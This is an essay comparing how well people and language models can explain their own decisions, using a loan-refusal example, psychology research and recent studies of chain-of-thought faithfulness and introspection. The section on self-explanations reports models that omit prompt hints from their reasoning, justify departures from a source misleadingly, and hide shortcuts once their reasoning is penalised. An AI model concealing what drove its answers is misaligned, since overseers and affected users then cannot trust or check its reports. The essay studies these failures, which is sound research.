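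These findings conflict less with the older ones than they first appear to. Morris and colleagues told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and asked them about attributes listed in a table. Nobody had listed position as an attribute for the shoppers choosing stockings. Together, the studies suggest that people can often say how much weight they gave to the things they knew they were considering, but may miss influences they would not think of as considerations. The loan officer probably knows that the default mattered more to him than the move, but his report is much weaker evidence of whether the applicant's accent mattered.

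The method also assumes that attributes do not interact. This assumption fails if an officer counts a recent move against an applicant only when the applicant also has a default, as the bank's formula mostly does. The fitted weights would then misdescribe his rule, and the comparison could treat a correct explanation of it as a mistake. Morris and colleagues found no sign that interactions were a serious problem for homes and films, and they point out that such errors would make people look less accurate than they are.

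### Judges, doctors and underwriters

Choosing between holiday films is very different from sentencing someone to prison, and Morris and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to choices about people. People making those choices may not want to know about their biases, or may know and hide them. The results are most likely to apply to work that resembles the experiment, such as comparing loan files that list the same facts in the same order. They are less likely to apply to a job interview or a bail hearing, where the person deciding also takes in someone's face, voice and manner of speaking.

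There is little direct evidence about professionals. In 1972 Paul Slovic and colleagues compared the weights that stockbrokers said they gave to facts about companies with weights fitted to their judgements, and found that the more experienced brokers described their weights less accurately. They studied only 13 brokers and assumed that all of them used the full weighted sum, an assumption that Morris and colleagues consider a flaw in much of the early work. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people understand their own decisions better as they gain experience.

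Much more research has measured how consistent professionals are. In a 1974 study, 50 American federal judges read identical files and chose a sentence for each defendant. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from 3 to 20 years in prison. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company whose underwriters independently priced the same cases. Its executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent.

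Doctors disagree too. Joann Elmore and colleagues reported in 2015 that 115 American pathologists, examining slides of breast tissue, agreed with an expert panel on 75 per cent of diagnoses. For atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), they agreed with the panel only 48 per cent of the time. When some of the pathologists looked at the same slides again months later, they repeated their own diagnosis of atypia only about half the time.

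Professionals who disagree may still know their own reasons. One judge may be strict about extortion and another lenient, and each may be able to say so. As with predictive multiplicity in models, a defendant could not learn from a full account of one judge's reasons that another judge would have given a much shorter sentence.

It is harder to explain why a professional would decide the same case differently on two occasions. Suppose that on Monday a loan officer refuses an applicant who has a default and a recent move, and on Thursday he approves an identical file. The default and the move were in both files, so they can't explain the difference. He may have learned something in between or changed his policy. If not, he probably can't name the cause. Similarly, if a language model decided the case, the random number that settled its answer would not be in the applicant's file.

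Many writers illustrate such hidden causes with a study of judges and meal breaks, but researchers dispute its interpretation. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Prisoners succeeded about 65 per cent of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and their chances recovered after the judge ate. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come just before a break. Danziger and his co-authors answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for lawyers.

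In 2016 Andreas Glöckner added that favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break would produce much of the pattern even if hunger didn't affect their judgement. The study is therefore poor evidence that judges don't know their own reasons. The sentencing and pathology studies are better evidence of inconsistency, because the researchers gave people the same cases.

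### Understanding other people's decisions

The applicant can't look inside the officer's mind, so she has to rely on his account and on her own idea of how loan officers think. People seem to overrate how well they understand the way others decide. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), asked about 1,200 people how well they understood a decision process. The three experiments concerned assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending, evaluating video interviews, and reading scans for signs of arthritis. In each experiment, some participants read that a person (a judge, recruiter or radiologist) did the job, and others read that an algorithm did it.

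Half of the participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 straight away. The other half first had to explain in detail how the judge, recruiter, radiologist or algorithm reached a decision and mark any gaps in what they knew. People often realize that they understand something less well than they thought when they try to explain it.

| Decider | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining | Difference |
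|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

People overestimated how well they understood both human and algorithmic decisions, but more so for human ones. After explaining the decisions, they rated their understanding of the judge and of the algorithm almost equally. They still felt that they understood the recruiter better than the recruiting algorithm, by 0.8 points.

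Bonezzi and his co-authors think people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume another person would make it similarly. To test this, they told some people that predicting reoffending was easy and others that it was very difficult. When people had to explain how the judge decided, their ratings of how well they understood the judge fell by 1.38 points if they thought the task was easy and by 0.48 if they thought it was difficult. The drops for the algorithm, 0.72 and 0.91, did not differ significantly. In another experiment, people first described how they differed from a radiologist. This reduced the drop for the radiologist from 1.06 to 0.36 but again made no significant difference for the algorithm.

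These experiments measured how well people felt they understood, not whether their explanations were right, so a lower rating after explaining might partly reflect modesty. Morris's study provides a more direct test. After seeing 100 of a stranger's choices, observers estimated the stranger's weights with moderate accuracy for homes and rather poorly for films. A loan applicant usually sees only one of her officer's decisions, so she has far less evidence.

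If people think they already understand how others make decisions, they have less reason to ask for explanations. In three further experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues found that people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The researchers ask whether society holds algorithms to an unreasonably high standard, given that human minds may be black boxes too. The illusion of understanding could equally mean that people ask too little of judges and recruiters.

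In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) surveyed about 400 Americans, giving them short descriptions of real defendants. Half of the participants read about cases in which a person or an AI program advised a judge on whether to grant bail, and the other half read about cases in which a human judge or an AI program made the decision. Participants rated several statements about responsibility on a seven-point scale, including one that the adviser or decision-maker should justify the advice or decision.

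In a survey by Lima and colleagues, people assigned the responsibility to justify decisions more strongly than any other kind, to both humans and programs. They expected slightly less justification from AI advisers than from human ones, by 0.17 points, but there was no significant difference when the program or the judge made the decision. The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general, and each of them rated both humans and programs, which may have encouraged them to treat the two alike.

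The two findings are also about different things, namely whether a decision should be justified and whether people want to see how it was made. People can believe that a judge and a program should both justify a refusal of bail, but want to see only how the program works, because they assume they know how a judge thinks. The loan applicant might accept "you have a past default" from an officer and fill in the rest from her own idea of sensible lending. If the bank's software gave her the same reason, she would be more likely to ask how it had weighed the default, although she may know just as little about how the officer weighed it.

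## Whether language models can report their own reasons

A language model can answer the applicant in the kind of sentence a loan officer would use. If a bank has a model read her file and she asks why she was refused, it might write, "You have a past default and have recently moved, and together these suggest a high risk." The bank's formula can't produce such a sentence, and LIME or SHAP would give her numbers. When a model explains its own answer in words, researchers call the explanation a self-explanation.

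Language models learn to write from human text, which includes many explanations of refused loans. A model could therefore produce a plausible explanation whether or not the default and the move had affected its answer. Nisbett and Wilson thought people similarly explain their choices by naming likely causes. But researchers can test a model's account more strictly than a person's. They can run the same model on an altered file without it having any memory of the original, and they can read or change the numbers inside the model as it runs.

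An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have affected that answer. Many models instead write their reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning can affect the answer, but it may leave out something else that did too.

### Written reasoning that omits an influence

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations would mention a bias introduced through the prompt. They reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position and wrote detailed reasoning for it, even when it was wrong. The reasoning didn't mention the position, and the shoppers who preferred the rightmost stockings had similarly left it out of their explanations.

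Later experiments used more obvious hints, such as a line in the prompt stating that the answer is C. Researchers asked each question with and without the hint, then counted how often the written reasoning mentioned the hint when it had changed the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Both models had been trained to reason at length before answering.

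These experiments may exaggerate how much models omit on harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. A model that has been given an answer doesn't need to reason its way to one, and some models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. But even necessary reasoning can be incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes models that made a mistake in a written step of a mathematics problem, never corrected it in writing, and still reached the right answer. A short loan file is probably closer to the easy cases. A capable model could decide it without writing anything, so its written reasoning may omit factors that affected the decision.

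The reasoning can also mention an influence but present it misleadingly. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied tasks in which models were told to follow a source text but sometimes departed from it. In 65 per cent of its reasoning texts, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. Claude's reasoning is more informative, but it can look responsible to a reader who doesn't know that the model was told to follow the source.

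In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning, and that the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

### Reporting preferences that researchers trained in

Experiments with hints test whether a model mentions an influence without being asked. A model that omits one might still be able to report it when asked directly. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Interpretability* by adapting the method psychologists use to compare the weights people say they give to attributes with their choices.

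Plunkett and colleagues invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between options of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. A character preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights.

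After training, each model made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how heavily the model weighted each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model to imagine making a choice and report those weights. The model could not see its earlier choices, so it could not infer the weights from them as an observer would. To check that common sense was not enough to answer accurately, the researchers asked the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, the same questions.

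| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in choices with intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Original model's reports with trained model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained model's reports with its own choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. They also tested the models on 100 new characters without training in any preferences for them, so the models had to use their own ideas about questions such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Training on accurate reports raised the correlation for these characters from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini, so the benefit extended beyond trained-in preferences. But common sense is harder to rule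 out as an explanation here, because a model's general knowledge about cereal could shape both its choices and its reports.

Plunkett and colleagues describe the figures after training as similar to the highest correlation found in people, 0.80 in Morris's study of homes. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, because Morris's figure is an average of each person's correlation, whereas Plunkett and colleagues pooled 500 weights from 100 characters into one correlation.

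The models' weights were also positive or negative at random, so a model could score well by reporting only the direction of each preference. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, reporting 100 for every positive weight and −100 for every negative one would score about 0.87, without any information about the strength of each preference. Getting only 81 per cent of the directions right would still score about 0.54 if the mistakes were unrelated to strength. People choosing homes presumably agree on most directions, such as preferring a better kitchen, so their scores depend more on knowing how much each attribute counts.

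Other differences favour the people. They described their own preferences just after making 100 choices that they could remember, while the models described a character's preferences without seeing any choices. However, the people had no training on correct answers. The figures show that both can report weights with some accuracy, but not which is more accurate.

They also don't show that the models introspected. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to choose like Macbeth might have taught it, as a side effect, to give matching reports that don't depend on how it makes choices.

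### How accurate reports develop

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for that dependence inside open models. They trained Qwen3 models on the same kind of choices by adding a small set of adjustable weights, called an adapter, to each model and leaving the original weights fixed. They never trained the models on reports.

The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose long before it could describe its choices. Early in training, the weights in its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models eventually chose about as well as the largest one but didn't learn to report the preferences they had acquired. For two of them, reports and choices were negatively correlated, which the researchers could not explain.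 A bank therefore can't assume that a model can describe how it decides just because it decides well.

Atkinson and colleagues removed parts of the adapter, one layer at a time, and found that information about preferences sat five or six layers earlier in the accurate reporter than in the inaccurate one. They suggest that the information has to appear early enough that the parts of the model that put things into words can use it. A further experiment supports this. A 14-billion-parameter model could not report accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers, but its reports were much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

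They then built 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair learned the same character's choices from the same data, but one started from the early version of the large model and the other from the late version. Both chose well, but only the one built on the late version reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the new adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. When the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task, accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of behaviour on the other task.

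This suggests that accurate reporters use some of the same machinery to choose and to describe their choices, as introspection would require. The measurement also doesn't depend on reading the reports, so it could in principle work where nobody knows the right answer. But similarity varied widely among the accurate reporters, and their range overlapped with that of the inaccurate ones, so it distinguishes the groups better than it classifies an individual model. Some accurate reporters had low similarity, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these models might be confabulating and happen to be right. All the accurate reporters in this comparison came from one late version of one model, so some of the difference could reflect another feature of that version.

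### Changing the input to test a stated reason

Users can test some self-explanations without looking inside the model. Suppose a bank asks a language model to pick one of several loan applicants, and the model writes that it rejected one because her file lists no employer. The bank could add an employer to her file and run the model again. If the missing employer had counted against her, the model should now be more likely to pick her.

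In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran this test on questions about films and people. A model read short profiles of several candidates, picked one, and then named a candidate it had ruled out and what was missing from its profile. In one case, a Llama model ruled out a 1921 film because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to that film. The sentence was false, but the test only required filling the gap the model had named. When Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence instead, the model kept its original answer.

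In the largest run, three models answered about 380 questions with four candidates each. In 25 cases, adding the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate and adding the irrelevant sentence did not. The reverse happened in 7 cases. This difference remained significant after correction for 12 comparisons. For three different models, the counts were 10 and 6, too close to show an effect. Rastogi had designed the experiment around another comparison, which added the same two sentences to a candidate that the model had not mentioned. Its result was not significant in the four-candidate run either.

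The clearest effect depended on where a sentence was added rather than on what it said. In a version with six candidates, Rastogi added the same irrelevant sentence to different candidates. In 36 cases the choice changed only when the sentence was added to the rejected candidate, and in 9 only when it was added to an unmentioned one. A model may tend to name its second choice as the one it ruled out, and a small edit may be enough to make that candidate its first choice. A changed choice after an edit is therefore weak evidence for the stated reason unless researchers also test an irrelevant edit in the same place.

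Rastogi also found that about 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. A reader can tell that something is wrong with those explanations without a second run. An early version of Rastogi's scoring program also made errors. It recorded a rejected candidate as the chosen one in 17 per cent of the responses where the right reading was clear, and would have produced six significant results instead of four.

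A choice that stays the same when a factor is changed is also hard to interpret. At a cut-off of 0.65, for example, the bank's formula would refuse the loan applicant even if she had not recently moved, but the move would still have lowered her score.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models from two families label film reviews as positive or negative and judge how one sentence related logically to another. Each model then rewrote the text as little as possible so that its own label would change, and labelled the new version. Larger models succeeded in changing their label more often, and each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. They also more often edited words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

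In one condition, Kalyvas and colleagues asked the models to identify the main reasons for their label before rewriting the text. The edits became smaller and closer to the human annotations, but they changed the label less often, so the explanations were less faithful even though they looked better.

This test may require less self-knowledge than it seems to. Changing "dreadful" to "wonderful" in a review would change almost any competent reader's judgement of it, so a large model might succeed because it understands reviews, without knowing anything particular about how it labels them. Plunkett's random preferences avoid this problem, because a model can't use common sense to work out that Macbeth likes low ceilings.

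### Training models to disclose influences

If models can learn to report weights more accurately, engineers might also train them to mention influences they now leave out. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a word or an opinion into a question and checked whether the answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that he wanted to help. After they insert "secretly", it answers that he wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention "secretly", but should leave it out if the insertion had made no difference.

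The score is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned the insertion. If half of the insertions changed the answer, a model that mentioned 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the others would score 0.6. A model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would score 0.

Cheah and colleagues first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For insertions of random words, the correlation between these responses and the truth rose from about 0 to 0.54 in Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 in Qwen. The models' explanations still did not mention the words that had mattered. A model can therefore learn to detect an influence without learning to include it in its explanations, so an omission doesn't prove that the information was unavailable to the model.

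The researchers then rewarded explanations directly for mentioning an insertion when, and only when, it had changed the answer. Scores for random words rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. Reported scores for planted opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, reached 0.66, but the figures for detecting these opinions and for disclosing them are identical, so the results for random words are safer to rely on. Because the researchers decided which insertions mattered by running the models before this training, some of the improvement may also have come from the training moving the models' answers closer to those earlier results.

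Disclosure also transferred poorly between kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama scored only 0.18 on planted opinions, and Qwen showed no benefit. This is a serious limitation for a bank, which would most want to learn about influences its engineers had not thought of.

*CRoS* (2026) describes another training method that made models acknowledge hints more openly. In one number-sequence problem, all seven models in a comparison switched from the correct answer, 1, to a hinted answer of 0. The model trained with the new method wrote "Considering the given answer of 0", which let readers see where its wrong answer came from. Some of the others invented reasoning to fit the hint.

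### What would count as introspection

An accurate report can come from several sources, only some of which involve introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspective awareness.

- **Accuracy:** the description of the internal state is true.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
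- **Internality:** this influence runs inside the model and not through text the model has already written.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model internally represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not merely produce a word that the state makes more likely.

When a model describes itself as a language model, the description is accurate, but the model may only be repeating something from its training, in which case the description isn't grounded. If a model refuses a loan and then works out a likely reason by reading its own refusal, its explanation fails the test of internality, even if the reason is right.

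Lindsey tested for these conditions with a method called concept injection. A researcher records the activity inside a model as it reads text in capital letters, then subtracts the activity for a similar text without them. The difference is a pattern that represents capitals. The researcher adds this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. The researcher therefore knows the correct answer, which is rare in studies of introspection.

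Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. It reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the patterns didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain the result. In one of the many failed trials, Lindsey injected the concept of the ocean, and the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

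Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the studies of choice blindness. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model replied that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the answer, it replied that the word was intentional. The model's reply apparently depended on a comparison of the word with this earlier activity, and not just on the text of the answer. Altering that activity could therefore also make the model report a choice it had not made.

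Critics have suggested that models in such tests might detect something abnormal without recognising what it is, or might just become more inclined to answer yes. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a harder task. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not infer the position from text it had already written. On average, the models named the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten. One of them, a Llama model, often gave false alarms, naming a position in 37 per cent of the trials without an injection.

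Zou and colleagues traced these reports to a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. One group of heads affected whether a model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers redirected those later heads to a different position, the models most often named that position instead. This is good evidence that the reports were grounded, although the researchers selected concepts that the models were relatively good at locating.

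Neither of these studies tested whether models know why they made a decision. Noticing that someone has added the concept of bread is very different from knowing that a default counted for more than an income. Lindsey also did not directly demonstrate a metacognitive representation, and warns that the models may have invented many of the details in their descriptions of injected thoughts.

### Whether a model's account explains its decision

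*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers have been too quick to accept language models' accounts of why people make choices. A model may predict that someone will turn down a gamble and add that the person dislikes losses. Wang points out that it could do this by predicting the choice from patterns and then attaching a reason from a psychology textbook. Accurate predictions and plausible reasons therefore aren't enough to show that the model has explained the choice.

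Wang proposes a "bridge standard" with four requirements. Researchers should specify what the explanation is supposed to identify, such as an attribute weight or a rule. They should show that the evidence would differ for a system that only predicts and tells plausible stories. They should use evidence that suits the claim. For example, to test whether fear of losses drove a choice, they might change what counts as a loss and see whether the choice changes. Finally, they should limit the claim to the tasks and people they studied.

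The standard concerns accounts of human decisions, but it is also useful for judging a model's account of its own. The experiments with invented characters come close to meeting it. They identify five weights, use random preferences to rule out common sense as an explanation for the reports, compare the reports with actual choices, and support a claim only about simple preferences of that kind. The sentence that a bank's language model might write to the refused applicant doesn't meet the standard, because a model that had ignored her default could have written the same sentence. Wang would presumably call it a rationale until the bank tests it.

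*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) casts doubt on both self-explanations and many of the tests for them. Asking for an explanation may itself change the decision, and a model may give different answers and explanations across runs on the same input. If a model refuses an applicant in seven runs out of ten, a single approval after the bank deletes her recent move from the file is weak evidence that the move affected the decision. The bank would have to compare refusal rates over many runs with and without the move.

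There is also evidence that models' explanations of their own decisions contain information about how they decide. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict what it will do. The explanations improved predictions for every model in the study, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best explanations reduced the number of wrong predictions by about a third. The result was similar for reasoning that models wrote before answering.

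This is hard to explain if self-explanations are only plausible stories unconnected to the models' criteria. It doesn't show that any particular explanation is complete, since an explanation could help with most cases but leave out the influence that decided an unusual one. Explanations improved steadily with model size in the Qwen3 family, but there was no clear trend among proprietary models.

People may also benefit less from a model's explanations than other models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered versions of yes/no questions, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, but their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Language models acting as judges improved by about 15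 to 31 points on average. Some of that gain may reflect a greater willingness to guess, because the judges could decline to predict. The study of people was small, but it would be worrying if explanations also raised loan applicants' confidence much more than their accuracy.

Some researchers respond that it is unfair to single out language models, because people's explanations are also selective and often come after the fact. Wang thinks this comparison supports caution. Psychologists treat what people say about their own decisions as evidence, and its value depends on how they obtained it and what they can check it against.

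## The argument that machines should meet only the human standard

If people and machines can both give false accounts of their decisions, it may seem unfair to demand better accounts only from machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) made the best-known case for this view in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They support a right to explanations of automated decisions, but object to the kind of explanation that many regulators and engineers want. In 2018, for example, a UK House of Lords committee said that no AI system should substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if this meant delaying some uses of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that judges, doctors and lenders can't explain their decisions that fully either.

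They give the example of lending, quoting a researcher who thinks human credit checkers rely heavily on the first few seconds and are more likely to lend to a well-groomed young applicant than to a dishevelled one. They also cite a review which found that publicity about a case affects judges and jurors similarly, although most try hard to be impartial. A judge can state how much each factor counted towards a sentence, but nobody can observe how the judge's brain arrived at those weights.

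Zerilli and colleagues conclude that regulators may be setting the bar too high for machines, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their case to two premises:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, then the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

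The conclusion follows from these premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Explaining decisions by beliefs and aims

Zerilli and colleagues also think that ordinary human explanations have the right level of detail. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to explain how something behaves: by physics and chemistry (the physical stance), by how its parts work together (the design stance), and by its beliefs and desires (the intentional stance).

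Suppose Mary stays home on a Saturday night and a friend asks why. A good answer is that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. A list of her brain states would be a worse answer, even if someone could produce it. Zerilli and colleagues argue that official decisions have the same form as Mary's decision. A judge who sentences an offender relies on more beliefs than Mary does, including beliefs about the law, but still decides what to do by reasoning from beliefs and goals.

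They recommend explanations for machines that serve a similar purpose. They take four styles from a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues, who illustrated them with car insurance examples. The loan applicant might receive these versions of them.

| Style | What the bank could tell her |
|---|---|
| Influence of each input | Your past default counted heavily against you, and your recent move counted less. |
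| Results for similar groups | Half of our past borrowers with a default would have qualified, as would half of those with a recent move. |
| A similar case | An earlier borrower also had a default and a recent move, and did not repay. |
| What would change the result | You would have got the loan without the recent move. |

Zerilli and colleagues think the first and last styles come closest to the reasons people give. None of the four styles requires the applicant to understand a neural network, and she could use the last one to plan her next application. But an explanation can have the right level of detail and still be false. If a post-hoc program misdescribed the model, the explanation in the first row of the table would sound just as much like a loan officer's reason. Zerilli and colleagues accept that usefulness and truth are different, and treat beliefs and desires as useful simplifications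 of what happens in the brain. That is a good reason to leave neurons out of an explanation, but a poor reason to leave out an accent that changed the decision.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) would drop the requirement to explain what caused a decision. They argue that an effective explanation must give the reasons that moved the decider to act, and that programs such as LIME and SHAP give, at most, reasons that justify the act. They would therefore trust a reliable system if its decisions had a good enough ethical justification. They compare this to American appeal courts, where judges check whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound and do not look for true motives. Muralidharan and Savulescu similarly argue that justifiability serves aims such as procedural fairness better than transparency does.

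Their proposal would apply one standard to people and machines, but a bank officer who disliked accents could meet it whenever the figures happened to support a refusal. Babic and his co-authors also imagine a formula for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it marks down patients who drive red sports cars. They say that understanding isn't sufficient for trust, because understanding this formula would reduce trust in it. But the example also supports transparency, because people who couldn't read the formula might go on trusting it when they shouldn't.

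### Are machines at least as transparent as people?

The philosopher Cameron Buckner defended a similar comparison in 2021, as part of a wider argument that critics fault neural networks for failings that people share. He calls the habit of judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human thought "anthropofabulation". For example, networks seem alien when researchers generate the image that most excites a given unit, because the results often look like impossible animals, such as a cross between a pig and a snail. But when other researchers applied this method to neurons in a live monkey, the images were just as strange.

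Buckner separates what caused a decision from whether the decision was correct. He thinks people confuse the two because they assume that anyone who can justify a choice has direct access to its causes, and he cites choice blindness as evidence against this assumption. He also describes a program that learned to attach human players' reasons to moves that software made in the video game *Frogger*. People preferred these reasons to more accurate reports, even though the reasons had no direct causal link to the moves. But Buckner allows that there may be good grounds to demand more from neural networks than from people. He therefore agrees with Zerilli and colleagues about how transparent machines are, but not necessarily about how transparent they should be.

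Reed and colleagues compare two explanations of an imagined crash in which a car hits a pedestrian. A human driver might say that the light was poor, that she took his flapping dark coat for a plastic bag, and that she braked hard when she realised her mistake. For a self-driving car, engineers might report that the software first put the probability that the object was a plastic bag at 0.82, because it processed data about the object's outline before data about its shape. It later put the probability that the object was a person at 0.91 and braked, but too late.

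The two explanations have the same main elements. The driver's sounds more definite, but it depends on her memory, and a civil court would ask only whether it was more likely than not to be true. Reed and colleagues call the apparent certainty of human explanations false, and they want the law to accept explanations stated as probabilities. Since they wrote both explanations, the example doesn't show how often engineers could produce one this clear. They point out that a person would have to turn the technical findings into a story.

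These arguments give good reasons to distrust what people say about their decisions. But as Peters (2022) points out in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, they do not rule out that people are sometimes more transparent than machines. Morris and colleagues have since found that people can report fairly accurately how much weight they gave different attributes in their choices.

#### Reasons as commitments

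Peters, who calls this line of thought the equal opacity argument, has a different objection to it. When people give a reason, they often commit themselves to acting on it later. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less, colleagues will probably criticise her for being inconsistent, so she has a motive to make experience count in future. Her stated reason may therefore become true of her later decisions even if it was false of the first one.

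A post-hoc explainer doesn't affect the model in this way. In Peters's example, a program attributes a model's prediction of reoffending to a person's age, when the model had used ethnicity. If the two are correlated, the explanation may predict many of the model's outputs, but it will stay false until a programmer notices. Peters also warns that people who hear human-sounding reasons from a machine may assume that its later decisions will be consistent with them.

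The commitment makes the recruiter easier to predict, but it doesn't make her first decision clearer. Peters accepts that people can't change the cause of a past decision. If a loan officer refused an applicant because of her accent but told her it was because of her default, his later consistency would not help her contest the refusal. It could also harm other people, because if he felt bound by what he had told her, he would start refusing people with a default and no recent move, most of whom repay.

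It is also unclear how often people keep to their stated reasons. Peters infers that they usually do, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But an applicant who sees only one of an officer's decisions can't notice an inconsistency, and the insurance executives underestimated the large disagreements among their own underwriters.

Engineers could also make a model's later decisions follow the reasons given for earlier ones, at least in part. Peters thinks this would defeat the purpose of a black box, because an explainer that fixed the model's outputs would make the model redundant. That is true of an explanation that covers every case, but a bank could make a narrower commitment. If it told the applicant that she would have got the loan without the recent move, its software could store that statement and approve her once the move no longer counted as recent, provided nothing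 else in her file had changed. The bank would keep this promise even if it had since replaced the model, though it might lose money on a few loans that the new model would have refused.

With a readable points table, the bank would not need to store any promises, because the stated reasons are the rules that the software applies. Peters accepts that people and readable models might regulate decisions together, and confines the argument to comparing one person with one automated system. Most lenders fit neither case, because their staff can read a model's explanations, object to them and retrain the model. The lack of a link between reasons and later decisions is therefore partly due to how an organisation chooses to work.

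Peters adds that an expert's intuition may rest on good reasons the expert has forgotten. A doctor who once learned explicit rules for a diagnosis may now recognise the disease at a glance. This can be a reason to trust the doctor, but it doesn't make the diagnosis easier to explain. Peters also acknowledges that people absorb prejudices this way.

#### Tests that only a machine allows

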